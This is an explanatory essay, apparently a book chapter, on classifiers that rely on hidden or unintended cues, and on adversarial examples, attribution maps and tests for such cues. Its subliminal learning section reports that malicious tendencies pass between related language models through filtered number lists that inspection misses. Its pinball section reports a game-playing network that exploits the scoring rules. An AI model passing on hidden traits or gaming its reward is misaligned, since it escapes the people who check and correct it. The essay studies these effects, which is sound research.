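To estimate how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting parameters. They counted an alteration as close to a bug if it barely affected the other four. About 40% of successful attacks fell below their loosest threshold for this effect when alterations were limited to 3 steps, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8. Attackers who can change the image more mostly end up changing features that all the networks use.

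This measure relies on the assumption that networks agree because of something in the data. But all five networks had the same design and training procedure, so they might agree because they share a weakness that comes from the design. Their agreement is stronger evidence that a result is not an accident of one network than that it reflects a pattern in the world.

### Are the features useful for anything else?

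Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature should help with more than one kind of learning. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort images using what each network had learned, and divided that accuracy by the accuracy reached when the same training method was used on ordinary images.

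On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. With labels, non-robust features did much better, reaching 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class.

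The comparison goes too far, because networks trained on the altered pictures correctly classified many ordinary test photographs, in which nobody had planted anything. A pattern can also predict labels without helping a network fill in a missing patch of an image. The experiment does show that the features are narrow, since a network seems to learn them mainly when it is trained to predict labels. This makes them less promising as hidden knowledge about cats and dogs.

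### Explanations based on how networks store information

Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern of activity across many units. These patterns overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. The interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same one. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises "cat" by 0.5.

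Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial examples arise from superposition, which is when a network stores more features than it has units. They used small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier is weaker because they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it.

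Gorton and Lewis also suggest a different reading of the relabelling experiment. The alterations may look like noise because they activate an odd combination of useful features at once, and a new network trained on them could learn those features. If so, the features could be as ordinary as fur and ears, even though people can't recognize them in the alterations. They propose this as a theoretical possibility and don't test it, but if true, it would remove much of the experiment's support for Boge.

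For this to work, separately trained networks would have to arrange their features similarly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that they can. In an artificial task, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements became more alike. The attacks closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can be vulnerable without it.

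Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many independent directions this set extends in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. The network's "cat" set therefore contains a vast number of images that look like static to people, and almost any photograph lies close to the set. Across 18 networks, those whose sets extended in fewer directions were harder to fool.

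This explains why a small alteration is enough to make a network classify an image as "cat", but not why a network trained on images altered this way would recognise unaltered photographs of cats. None of these accounts excludes the others, and Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have no consensus on the basic mechanism. The relabelling result has held up, and networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from alterations that look meaningless to people. It remains unclear whether those alterations contain unfamiliar features or scrambled versions of familiar ones.

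### Can people see them after all?

People may be slightly sensitive to the same alterations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two almost identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, whether or not the photograph contained one. The researchers had altered the pixels of one version to make networks more likely to answer "cat". They had added the same alteration to the other version but flipped it left to right, which kept its strength but misaligned it with the picture.

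With unlimited time, participants chose the networks' favoured version roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew with the size of the alteration, which ranged from 2 to 16 steps. It also appeared when both versions were altered to fool networks, each towards a different class, so participants weren't simply picking the messier picture.

Earlier studies disagreed about more conspicuous adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could often predict which label a machine would choose. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) attributed much of this success to educated guesses from colours and the limited choice of labels. It found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance under tighter controls.

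The newer result avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't mean the features are readable. People can slightly prefer one of two pictures without being able to say what differs between them, much as Hans's questioners moved their heads without noticing.

### Artefacts and real patterns

Buckner accepts that some of these features are useful and asks whether scientists should rely on them. He thinks the debate has been limited to two options, noise and signal, and adds a third, the artefact. An artefact can help with prediction, but it comes at least partly from the method of observation. For example, a lens flare in a photograph contains information about where the sun is, but the bright discs in the image are not objects in the sky.

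His example from mathematics is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the approximation overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. Engineers can therefore use the overshoot to locate the jump very well, even though it misrepresents the signal's height there.

An unreadable feature could also be real. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks drab to us may look strikingly patterned to them. Buckner speculates that proteins also contain complex patterns that people cannot see, spread along the whole chain, and that these help networks predict how the protein folds.

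Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", so these observations alone don't explain why we expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that picks out properties worth generalising from. Networks don't share that history, and Buckner argues that the properties they pick out could sometimes be better for prediction. It is therefore a weak objection to a feature that people find it unnatural.

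Buckner suggests several ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers can look for a feature's origin in the network's design. For example, image generators used to produce faint checkerboards until engineers traced them to the way the networks enlarged pictures. Researchers can also check whether very different methods find the same feature, although it is hard to know which differences matter before knowing where the feature comes from. Finally, they can try to change the feature and see whether anything else changes. Buckner gives the example of a migraine aura, a jagged shimmer in his vision, that he used to get when sunlight flickered through a particular forest. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but suppressing it with medicine would not have changed the forest.

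The experiments on adversarial examples already provide some of this evidence, but it is mixed. Networks of different designs learn the same non-robust features, which is evidence that the features are not an accident of one design. But the features lose most of their usefulness when the learning method changes, as they might if they were artefacts. Superposition would explain how they could arise inside the network. None of these experiments tested whether changing a real object, such as a cat, also changes a non-robust feature.

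Whether a feature counts as an artefact depends on purpose too. A director who adds lens flares to a science-fiction film wants them there, so Buckner wouldn't call them artefacts of that film. His distinction also differs from the one between features that generalise and cues. A lens flare reveals the sun's position in every picture taken with the same lens, so an artefact can predict perfectly as long as the equipment stays the same.

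### Race in medical images

Medical images are a better test than photographs of cats of whether networks can find things people don't know about, since people are already good at recognising cats. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists have no known way to see in a scan. The networks' AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and was 0.81 on mammograms. Performance stayed high on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

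The researchers tried to find the signal by removing information from the images. They blurred some X-rays to remove fine detail, and removed the gradual changes in brightness from others to leave only fine detail. Networks could still predict race, even from filtered images that people could no longer recognise as X-rays. Covering parts of the image didn't stop them either. The information therefore seems to be spread across the body and across coarse and fine detail, which would make it hard to filter out.

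The researchers also tested explanations that a doctor might suggest. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses and breast density in the mammograms each reached 0.61. Darker-skinned patients might have denser bones on average, so the researchers capped the brightness of the brightest areas, where bone appears. The networks still scored about 0.95 at identifying Black patients. These tests rule out each explanation as the whole answer, but not a combination of many weak signals, which deep networks are good at using.

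Later work has found some features that may contribute to these predictions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at another institution, but they predicted race less well, and that ability didn't carry over to the other institution. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between the groups of patients. This doesn't explain the earlier scores, which came from X-rays, but it shows that a network can predict race without relying on a direct sign of it in the body.

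In a 2024 study of two large chest X-ray collections, William Lotter found that technical settings used to take and process the images influenced networks' predictions of race. Some of this influence reflected differences in how the original hospitals had imaged their patients. Neither study found a single feature that accounts for the results of Gichoya and colleagues.

The finding is an example of the Actually Smart Hans Problem only if the task is to predict the race in a patient's record. For that task, the feature predicts well at new hospitals, and nobody can say what it is. Even so, it might not work in Brazilian hospitals as it does in American ones, because race is a social category whose boundaries differ between countries.

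For a network that diagnoses disease, the same feature, race, could be a cue like the hospital markers in the pneumonia X-rays. If an illness is more common among Black patients at one hospital because of poverty or poor access to care, using race would lower the network's error there but cause more mistakes where the pattern was different. The same feature can therefore belong in different cells of the grid, depending on what the network is for.

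*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) warns that training a new classifier to read race from a diagnostic network's internal numbers does not show whether the network uses race in its diagnoses. The classifier may succeed even if the diagnoses do not depend on race. The same caution applies to other surprising abilities, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.

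### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In the relabelling experiment, a new network learned from patterns that another network had helped to create, even when the two had different designs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in language models in *Subliminal Learning*, but it depends on the models being closely related.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They then had it continue lists of random numbers and discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the permitted format. They trained a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

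Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. One teacher had become generally malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the rest gave malicious answers to almost 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with below 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

Several results count against the explanation that the lists contained a subtle code for owls that any sufficiently capable model could read. Language models could not reliably pick out the lists by trait, and showing a model the lists in its prompt, without training on them, didn't pass on the trait. Most importantly, the effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. It did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same parameters.

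A shared starting point matters because of how training adjusts parameters. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. One step of training the student to copy the teacher moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

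The dot product of this step with Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative. So the step moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it. This holds for any input, whether numbers or sentences about owls. If the student started from different parameters, its table J would be different, and the step would have no particular relation to the change that gave the teacher its preference for owls.

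Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. Real training takes many steps, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trait will spread in practice, and with the open model Qwen2.5-7B only some animal preferences did. They also showed the effect with a small teacher network that classified handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a student to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student saw no digits in training, yet it classified more than half of the test digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same parameters as the teacher.

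The lists of numbers fit the idea of an unreadable feature only loosely. Learning a new concept, such as damping, would not help a person find the owl trait in the numbers, because their effect depends on the parameters of the model that trains on them. The trait would look like an artefact under Buckner's test of trying very different methods, since unrelated models don't pick it up. It would still influence how a new model behaves if a company trained that model on the output of its sibling.

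A person or an unrelated model inspecting the data could therefore miss the problem. A more direct check would be to train two students on the same lists, one starting from the teacher's initial parameters and the other from different ones, and compare their answers to questions about animals.

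## Finding the cue with attribution maps

Once the trials with blinders had narrowed the search to sight, Pfungst found the head jerk by watching von Osten closely. Researchers who suspect that an image classifier relies on a cue have thousands of pixels to search, so they often narrow the search with an attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the predictor's output. They usually show the scores as colours in a heatmap next to the original picture. High scores on a logo in a photograph of a horse would suggest that the classifier may rely on the logo.

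"Contributed" can mean several things. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP; Bach and colleagues, 2015) divides the output among the pixels, so that their scores add up to it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. LRP put high scores on the ball. Sensitivity analysis put higher scores on the area around the ball, where a ball would have changed the network's output most.

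### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below, called activations, by weights and adds up the results. LRP starts from the network's output and works backwards, one layer at a time. At each unit, it divides the unit's relevance among the inputs in proportion to each input's contribution to the sum, which is its activation times its weight.

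Suppose a unit receives activations of 1 and 2, with weights of 3 and 1. The inputs contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the unit's output is 5. If this is the network's final output, the unit has a relevance of 5, and its inputs get relevances of 3 and 2. The second input has the larger activation but gets the smaller share because its weight is lower. If the unit were in a hidden layer, with a relevance of 10 from the layer above, its inputs would get 6 and 4.

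An input that feeds several units adds up its shares from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of input i, R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j, and the sum over k covers all of unit j's inputs. Each layer has the same total relevance as the layer above it, apart from the effect of constants that some units add to their totals.

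Negative weights complicate this. If the second weight in the example were −1, the contributions would be 3 and −2, and the output would be 1. Contributions can also nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and the formula turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 30 and −29. One variant, the ε-rule, prevents such extreme scores by adding a small number to the total before dividing. Another, the αβ-rule, shares out the positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β. The variants score the same unit, with contributions of 3 and −2, differently:

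| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | −2 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the sums can't show which map is right. One way to choose is to hide the inputs a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's performance drops. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selects the rules for each network this way, by masking genes.

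### Horses with a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep network that had already learned from a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summaries. Their scores for recognising horses were almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. (The measure, average precision, is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with horses above those without.)

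In the maps, the deep network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, while the other classifier's were on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the benchmark's organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where many horse pictures had watermarks. Users of the benchmark had overlooked the tags for almost a decade.

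Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly classified this picture as not a horse, but classified it as a horse after they added the tag.

The edits show that the tag could decide the classifier's answer, but not how often it did. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many of those in another way. It similarly relied on water in the lower part of the picture to recognise boats, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

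### Sorting thousands of maps

Checking maps one by one is slow, and a person may miss a cue that appears in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few from each group:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the photographs of horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
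3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the pattern of links. Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue near zero, so four small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest four groups.
5. Inspect examples from each group, especially the unusual ones.

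SpRAy found four groups of attribution maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a cue in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph at the sides or top by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and one group of maps highlighted it. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the cue. When they changed the type of padding, the network's output for aeroplanes changed strongly.

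SpRAy compares where the scores are high, so it can put the same cue in different groups if its position varies, as it did with the tag. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark in a different place in each photograph would probably produce several groups, none of them labelled "watermark". Some researchers nonetheless use SpRAy's groups as labels when they retrain a predictor to ignore a cue.

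Hinns and Martens instead have a second program mark named parts of each picture, such as "mane" or "hooves", and average the scores within each part. In a test with watermarked pictures, the watermark averaged 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. This works wherever the watermark appears in the picture, but only if someone thinks to look for a watermark or the second program marks it without being told to.

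### The pinball player that nudged the table

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network trained to increase its score in the Atari 2600 game Video Pinball. It played better than people. The heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles players normally use to keep the ball on the table. The network controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table.

The network first steered the ball to a pipe at the top right and passed it through exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. Meanwhile, the map highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that changed with each pass. After the fourth pass, the highlighting on the icons disappeared and a pipe at the top left became prominent. The network then bounced the ball through that second pipe over and over, scoring each time. On a real machine, a few hard shoves would trigger the tilt mechanism and end the player's turn.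 The video game penalised only nudging that was too frequent or too strong, and the network kept its nudging within that limit.

Nudging is a less clear example of Clever Hans behavior than relying on the copyright tag, because the network's task was to score points in this particular game, and it succeeded. It would fail only on a real table or in a new version of the game with stricter rules. Researchers could also have learned that it never used the flippers from a log of its button presses, without any heatmap. The heatmaps also suggest that it used the icons to keep count, which researchers could test by deleting the icons from the screen.

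The researchers used LRP to follow how a network's strategy for Breakout developed. They saved 200 versions of the network during training and computed each version's maps on the same recorded frames. Relevance first rose on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, it rose on the tunnels at the sides of the wall, which good players dig to get the ball behind the bricks. Sensitivity analysis didn't reveal this last change.

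### Watermarks with and without information

A copyright tag also stands out from its surroundings, so a map might highlight it whatever the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset, two of which had a pale, translucent watermark near the top of some pictures. In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was informative. In the second, half of each had it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points.

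The table gives the networks' average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 in the first row shows that these networks used the watermark. As in the earlier worked example, a cue that had become random reduced performance more than one that was missing.

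The researchers then computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods, including two forms of LRP. They divided the average score of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average score of the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. The watermark was therefore about as bright in the maps whether the network had learned to use it as a cue, had learned that it was uninformative, or had never seen it.

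Among the networks trained with watermarks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 61% and 70% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%. The ratio was consistently a little higher when the watermark had been informative, but the difference was too small to help someone looking at a single map. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also gave watermarked areas higher scores.

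A second experiment, with animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole pictures. Networks trained when brightness was informative relied on it heavily, as their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it became uninformative. Yet four of the five methods gave brightness more relevance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the networks had learned. Deconvolution, an older method that traces patterns back through the network, gave brightness more relevance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only when brightness had been informative in training.

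### Why an uninformative mark can score highly

Part of the reason is LRP's rule that a pixel's contribution is its value times its weight. If the computer stores black as 0, a black pixel contributes nothing, however important its darkness is. Suppose a predictor's output is 3x, where x is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. At a brightness of 0.9, the pixel contributes 2.7. If the computer instead stores darkness, d = 1 − x, the same predictor becomes 3 − 3d. The picture and the output are unchanged, but the pixel now contributes −3 × 0.1 = −0.3, one-ninth the size, and the constant 3 accounts for the rest.

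Clark and colleagues reversed the coding in this way and retrained their networks, which performed about as well as before. The watermark now tended to lower the scores in its area under the ε-rule, but it still raised them under the αβ-rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues knew about the problem with black pixels and used a different rule at the lowest layer for the Atari games, whose backgrounds are black.

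A feature that contains no information about the signal can also help a predictor by removing noise from another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple case with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The predictor recovers the signal exactly by calculating x₁ − x₂. If s is 2 and d is 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and the basic LRP rule gives them relevances of 5 and −3. The second input gets a large score although it contains no information about the signal. Similarly, a network might use the visible edge of a watermark to reconstruct the part of a dog's ear underneath it.

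Researchers disagree about whether a map should highlight suppressors. Clark and colleagues think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the right answer, since people use maps to look for cues. But *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that two features can be informative together even when neither is alone. A map that left out both would be misleading. A map that includes suppressors may be accurate about what the network uses, but someone looking for cues could mistake a harmless suppressor for one.

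Suppression doesn't explain the results for the watermark. Its scores were highest for the networks that had never seen one, and nothing in their training would have taught them to subtract it. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs had watermarks, which suggests that the mark made them slightly more likely to answer "cat". Some of the relevance on the watermark may therefore have been correct. That explanation is weaker for the networks trained with an uninformative watermark, whose AUC was about 0.89 in every test.

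### How far the criticism goes

The experiment was limited to small networks of one general type and the default settings for each method, partly to match the earlier work. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores. A map that kept them might have shown the watermark as evidence for "dog" only where it had been informative. The watermark was also a weaker guide than the animals. It would give an AUC of 0.80 by itself, so even the networks that used it would predict better by relying mainly on the cats and dogs.

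LRP's developers do not seem to have replied directly, but some of their earlier results are hard to explain by salience alone. In the Breakout experiment, the frames were identical for all 200 versions of the network, so the growing relevance on the tunnels must have come from changes in the network. The padding beside the aeroplanes was plain blue, with few edges that could produce a high score. The deep network's map also didn't highlight the copyright tag on the horse photograph, although the tag was just as visible in its input as in the Fisher vector classifier's. This last comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers.

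Hinns and Martens provide some further evidence that maps change with the training pictures. They trained one network on pictures in which each action had a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another on more varied pictures. The second network's maps showed more relevance on people and generally less on rock and water. In their watermark test, the watermark's rank among the parts of the picture changed with the share of training pictures that had a watermark.

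These results and those of Clark and colleagues are compatible if maps respond to both the picture and the network. Comparing several networks on the same picture cancels out the picture's effect. But someone checking a single classifier usually has no version trained without the cue to compare it with. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a more gradual test, training separate classifiers as the share of training images with a planted coloured block goes from 0% to 100%. A good attribution method should give less relevance to the real contents of the pictures as the classifiers rely more on the block.

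The usual check on a map would not have revealed the problem. Researchers often remove the inputs with the highest scores first and see whether the output falls faster than when they remove inputs at random. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) uses a version of this check to support LRP maps of brain recordings. But in the example with a disturbance, setting the second input to zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so a suppressor easily passes the check. The pointing game, another check, tests whether the highest score falls on the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Samek and Müller note that this would penalise an accurate map of a Clever Hans predictor, because such a map should have its highest score on the cue.

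### From a suspicion to a test

The conclusion about the copyright tag still holds because it didn't depend on the map alone. The map highlighted the tag, and the edited pictures confirmed that removing or adding it changed the answer. Even if the map had highlighted the tag only because it stood out, the result for the sports car would be the same. The conclusion about the padding has similar support, because changing the padding changed the network's output.

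Without such a test, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces, and presents heatmaps in which its reliance on a watermark "can clearly be seen". The classifier may well rely on the watermark, but the networks that Clark and colleagues trained without any watermarks produced maps that looked the same, so the heatmaps alone can't establish that it does.

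A map can also miss a cue. Under some rules, a dark mark may get almost no relevance because the computer stores it as a number near zero. A rare cue may not appear in any of the maps that a person inspects. Hinns and Martens also cite evidence that maps don't always reveal a cue even in pictures where the predictor uses it. Maps that show no cue are therefore not good evidence that a predictor uses only valid features.

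### Where a feature is and what it is

The map only highlighted some pixels in a corner, which the researchers easily recognised as a copyright tag because such tags are familiar. Samek and Müller describe this need for human interpretation as a general limitation of heatmaps, and warn that the interpretation can be difficult and may be wrong. If the feature were unreadable, people could see where it was on the map but would have no concept to apply to it.

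In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) give an example with a feature that doctors understand. They trained a network on heart recordings to detect whether the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, was narrow (at most 85 milliseconds) or wide (at least 105). It was right about 95% of the time. LRP correctly put high scores on the tall parts of the signal, but a network that measured the height or steepness of the spikes could have produced a similar map. Width depends on where a spike starts and ends, so no single point on the trace contains it.

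The researchers, including Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, who had also worked on the copyright tag study, described each ten-second recording as a sum of up to 150 standard waveforms. They chose these from a library of 300,000 with known widths and positions, then passed the relevance back to the waveforms instead of to the points on the trace. The results indicated that the network mainly detected wide complexes. The method depends on a library that people can read. If the network had used a property that nobody had thought to include, its relevance would have gone to whichever waveforms resembled it, or to a leftover term for everything the library didn't capture.

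Heatmaps also don't show how features combine. Suppose a predictor outputs "yes" when exactly one of two pixels is bright. A heatmap might highlight the bright pixel without showing that the output also depended on the other pixel being dark. Samek and Müller make the same point about brain scans, where a heatmap can mark individual regions without showing whether they matter separately or only as a group.

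When a feature is spread across an image, even an accurate map may do little to narrow the search for it. The networks that predicted race from X-rays still worked when researchers covered parts of the image or removed much of its detail, so an accurate map might highlight most of the body. The alterations in adversarial examples can also involve every pixel.

Because salience affects attribution maps, people reading them can also mistake an unreadable feature for a familiar one. Clark and colleagues note that brain lesions often stand out in scans, as cancerous cells do under a microscope. A doctor who saw a lesion highlighted would naturally conclude that the network had recognised it, even if the network had relied on a faint pattern elsewhere.

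A map can still help when an unreadable feature is confined to a small area. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite genetics research that used a classifier's explanations to identify the short sequences that were decisive in locating splice sites, the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. Biologists can then study those sequences without knowing in advance why they matter. SpRAy might also reveal that a predictor treats some inputs differently from the rest before anyone understands the difference. But an unfamiliar group of maps could come from a cue, such as traces of one scanner, or from a feature that generalises well, and the maps alone would not show which.

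## Testing a predictor by changing its inputs and tasks

An attribution map highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but researchers had to edit the photographs to show that the tag changed the classifier's answer. Tests like this don't require access to a predictor's parameters, because the tester only chooses the inputs or the task and compares the answers. Some tests require a suspected cue, while others can reveal a problem before anyone knows what the cue is.

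### From missing parts to new tasks

One test withholds the part of the input that should matter and checks whether the rest is enough for a good score. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,507 microscope pictures of follicles, the structures in an ovary that hold egg cells. A "growing" follicle has at least two layers of granulosa cells around the egg, and a "primordial" one has a single layer. Growing follicles also tend to be larger. A rule based only on whether a follicle is large or small would classify 1,235 of the 1,507 correctly, or 82%. A high score on these pictures is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise the layers. The test can't show that a network relies on size, though, because a network given the whole picture may still use the cells.

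Another test changes only the suspected cue. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender did this with artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background. The network classified the square as dark or bright. In training, 98% of the dark squares had a bright background and 98% of the bright squares had a dark one. They then made new pictures that combined every brightness of the square with every brightness of the background. The network's answer depended almost entirely on the background. It had scored 97.5% on validation pictures, which developers set aside to choose between versions of a network, but it scored 51.1% when all four combinations of dark or bright square and dark or bright background were equally common. Real photographs are harder to edit this cleanly. If the suspected cue is a person's gender,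 for instance, changing it also changes the hair, the make-up and the shape of the jaw.

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular unintended cue can still test a predictor by changing only the valid feature. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on the blog Error Statistics, describes an experiment in which people and networks learned to sort objects from labelled examples. The right category depended on how an object's parts were arranged. When the researchers kept the parts but moved the upper one below the other, people changed their answer and the network did not. The network must have been using something other than the arrangement, and we can conclude this without knowing what it used. But the test requires people to know the valid feature, which they don't in the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network that does change its answer may also be using another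 cue alongside the valid feature.

Testing on data from another source requires only correct labels. The pneumonia networks were tested this way on the X-rays from Indiana. But a new hospital differs in many ways at once, so the cause of a lower score is unclear. Delzer and Bender ran a narrower version with tissue pictures from two hospitals, one of which produced pinker images. In training, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the tumours from the other. The network scored 99.0% on validation pictures with the same split, but 55.3% on pictures in which each hospital supplied as many tumours as healthy samples. The hospitals were the same in both tests, so the drop must come from the changed mix.

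The last test is to give the predictor a new task that needs the same knowledge. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. About 90% of the models' top predictions for the next move were legal, which suggests that they kept track of the board. The researchers then trained a model further to write out the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The model had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. A model may also fail this kind of test despite having the knowledge, because a small amount of extra training may not be enough for it to apply that knowledge to the new task.

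### Pictures that flip the answer

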